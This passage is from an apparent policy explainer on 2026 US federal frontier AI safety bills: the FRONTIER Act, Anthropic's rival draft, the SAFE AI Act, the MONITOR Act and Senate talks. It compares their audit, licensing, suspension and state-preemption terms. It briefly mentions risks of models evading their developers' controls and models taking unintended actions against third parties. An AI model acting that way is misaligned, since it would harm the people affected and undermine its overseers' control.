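The July bill won over some critics of the June draft, and OpenAI supports part of it. But it is very unlikely to pass before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its two lead sponsors, Trahan and Obernolte, no longer support the same text. In November Trahan proposed a revised version that would let states keep their own stronger laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

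### Reactions to the June draft and the July bill

The sponsors emphasize different things about the July bill. Franklin stressed its restraint, saying in a statement reported by Ripon Advance that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". Trahan called it "the strongest frontier AI safety legislation ever introduced" in a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases. The two descriptions are compatible because the bill would put fairly heavy duties on very few companies.

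Public Knowledge, an advocacy group for consumers' rights online, supports the bill, according to Trahan's release. Trahan said her office had worked to address the group's criticisms of the June draft. LawAI concluded in its commentary on that draft that it "should not be passed" in that form, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July bill made both changes, and Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, then gave it the high praise quoted on its introduction. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic, and on 23 July called the bill an improvement that still needed "critical changes".

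The clearest opposition was to the June draft. The Washington Examiner found opponents among industry, civil society and labor groups. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) also reported objections from unions and consumer advocates, although Trahan had said the draft "protects workers". The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft within hours.

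Not all of these groups opposed the July bill. By then the sponsors had dropped the workforce title and greatly narrowed the limits on state law, which had been the main complaint. At least one critic, Public Knowledge, changed its mind. Similarly, groups that endorsed the July bill do not necessarily support Trahan's revision.

### OpenAI's partial support

At a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington on 15 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the bill's requirement for independent assessment. This was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI had previously supported some state AI laws.

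OpenAI's endorsement matters because the company would almost certainly be in the bill's top tier and have to pay for a verifier. It came eight weeks after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, when opposing outside checks would have been awkward. But OpenAI supported only parts of the bill, so Lehane's statement is weak evidence of what the company thinks about emergency orders or daily fines.

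The accord that Google, Meta and other companies signed with President Trump two weeks later is even weaker evidence. A company that promises to hire an outside auditor on its own terms may not want a licensed verifier with a legal right to its records.

### Anthropic's rival draft

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's 16 October report that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a confidential draft of its own bill. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this and said the draft reflected policies the company had advocated since June. The differences between the draft and the FRONTIER Act suggest what Anthropic would change in the Act, though promoting a rival draft doesn't prove that the company opposes it.

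The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ most in how the government could stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act first, and the developer might wait weeks for a court to review the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to ask a federal court to block the model and make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators.

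The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). A judge would probably consider that anyway, since the department would have to prove the danger to win. But in a close case, the one-sided instruction would help the developer.

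The draft also covers fewer dangers than the FRONTIER Act. According to Politico, it is limited to risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models evading their developers' controls. It might therefore not cover a model that helped someone make nerve gas, whereas the FRONTIER Act expressly includes chemical weapons.

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license. They could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Bullock expects such evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, and he has the same worry about auditors in Illinois. But the draft would forbid fees that depend on an evaluation's results, whereas the July bill leaves such fees for licensed verifiers to regulation.

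Hashim considers Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act but thinks it has better provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research. Its provisions on state law are mostly similar, except that they would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

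After the February ban on its products and the June export directive, Anthropic has reason to want judges involved early. But quick court review of emergency orders would give the company much of the protection it wants without requiring the Commerce Department to win a lawsuit before stopping a dangerous model.

### The White House

The White House's skepticism toward the June draft fits the administration's broader argument that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive in AI. A news report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office describes that argument.

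The administration's policy has since become stricter. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also describe government approval before release as the administration's current approach in practice. The White House would now find it hard to argue that requiring outside audits is too demanding.

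The White House might still prefer to run such a system without Congress. Officials can change the terms of an informal system, whereas the bill's exclusivity clause would limit them. The July bill would give Trump some of the national uniformity he has asked for. Trahan's revision would give him less, so the White House has less reason to accept the revision's limits on executive power.

### The main rivals in Congress

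The proposals differ most in who would test a model, whether the developer would need permission to release it, and what would happen to state law.

| Proposal | Who would test? | Would release need approval? | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed private verifiers | No, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model in an emergency | Displaces new obligations on three subjects |
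| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Independent verification organizations | No, but the government could block a dangerous model | Keeps stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block release | Keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Independent verification organizations | Yes | Keeps stronger state laws |
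| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, September 2025 | Department of Energy | The developer must take part in the testing program first | No preemption clause |
| Senate leaders' talks, September 2026 | Undecided | The government could block certain models | Overrides state AI laws |

Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, wrote the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. The act would have government evaluators test models before a company releases them or uses them internally. No developer would pay its own examiner, but the government would have to hire many more specialists.

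The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a rule Hugging Face could presumably have used against OpenAI. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast companies' models gain abilities or how many resources companies put into development, and require companies to keep people meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the government stop a particular dangerous training run but not set a general pace for development.

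Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills by Trahan, Schiff and the Jacobs group, but they criticize the 18-month wait before most of it would take effect. That is slow for AI, but licensed verification under the FRONTIER Act would probably take longer. If both bills became law on 1 March 2027, most of the SAFE AI Act would apply from September 2028, probably about a year before verifiers issued their first reports under the FRONTIER Act.

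Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, proposed the MONITOR Act in the same week. In September he had written, in Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions. His bill would create a federal licensing system that requires approval before each release of an advanced model. A bad assessment could keep a product off the market, so it would presumably matter much more than under the FRONTIER Act. Developers would also have a stronger reason to look for a lenient verifier, so the rules on independence would have to be stricter.

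Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed government testing a year earlier in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing program, and supply the information the department requested, before deploying an advanced model. It doesn't clearly require the model to pass the tests. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department oversees the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, so it already has secure facilities and experts on some of the worst dangers.

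Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes a Reuters report on talks between the majority leader, John Thune, the Commerce Committee chairman, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

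The argument over state law has also moved quickly. Six months after the June draft, Trahan, Schiff and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act all wanted to let states go further than Congress. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Jacobs called her group's proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wanted to leave room for safeguards in Utah and elsewhere. Maloy's support shows that a Republican can back strict federal rules without demanding preemption in return.

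The change may also explain why Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revision. He and Franklin promoted the July bill partly as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and the revision gives up much of that benefit. But neither sponsor has publicly given this as the reason.

### What has happened to H.R. 9925

The House referred the bill to two committees in July. In August, according to Kelley, Subramanyam was pushing for a September markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. As of 9 September, LegiScan's copy of the House record listed no action after the referral.

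Even committee approval would not have guaranteed a vote by the full House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

The Senate also moved slowly. Cruz canceled a markup planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. In September he said only that his committee might hold one.

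On 19 November, the day Jacobs and her colleagues published their outline, Trahan released a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act and promised to release the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revision does not change H.R. 9925, which keeps its July wording unless a committee or the House amends it.

To become law in this Congress, H.R. 9925 would have to pass the House and Senate and get the president's signature by 3 January, with the holidays in between. Congressional leaders could attach it to a must-pass bill, such as one that funds the government, but that seems unlikely now that the lead Democratic sponsor prefers a different version.

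Any bill that has not passed by the end of a Congress dies. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and must go through committee again, even if a committee or one chamber had already approved it. This also applies to Schiff's and Hawley's bills. The SAFE AI Act would lose less progress because it is still a discussion draft.

The practical effect on the FRONTIER Act is mostly delay. If a successor bill with the same timetable became law at the end of 2027, and the first license again took a year, the first assessment reports would be due around the middle of 2030.

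### What the November elections changed

Democrats will retake Congress in January, as Hashim and colleagues note. The House majority chooses committee chairs and largely controls which bills get a vote, so Trahan will have a much better chance of getting her bill a hearing, especially since she already sits on the subcommittee most likely to handle it. A Democratic Senate majority would also take control of the Commerce Committee from Cruz and could drop the preemption terms he and Thune were discussing.

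The elections did not give Democrats the power to pass a bill alone, so any successor bill will need Republican votes and probably President Trump's consent. Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Some of those votes may exist. Maloy and Hawley have each supported federal rules stricter in some ways than the July bill. Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran has argued in Transformer that his party should respond to voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Trahan wrote there that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to act. Transformer's poll also found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown in AI.

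The hardest part of a deal will be state law. Trump and many Republicans want one national standard, but Democrats now have more reason to refuse because they will control the congressional agenda and expect states to pass stronger laws if Congress does nothing. Developers that fear those laws may accept tougher federal rules in exchange for limits on the states. The July 2026 bill was an attempt at that bargain, but Democrats will probably ask for more in 2027, such as a requirement that developers fix the problems verifiers find.
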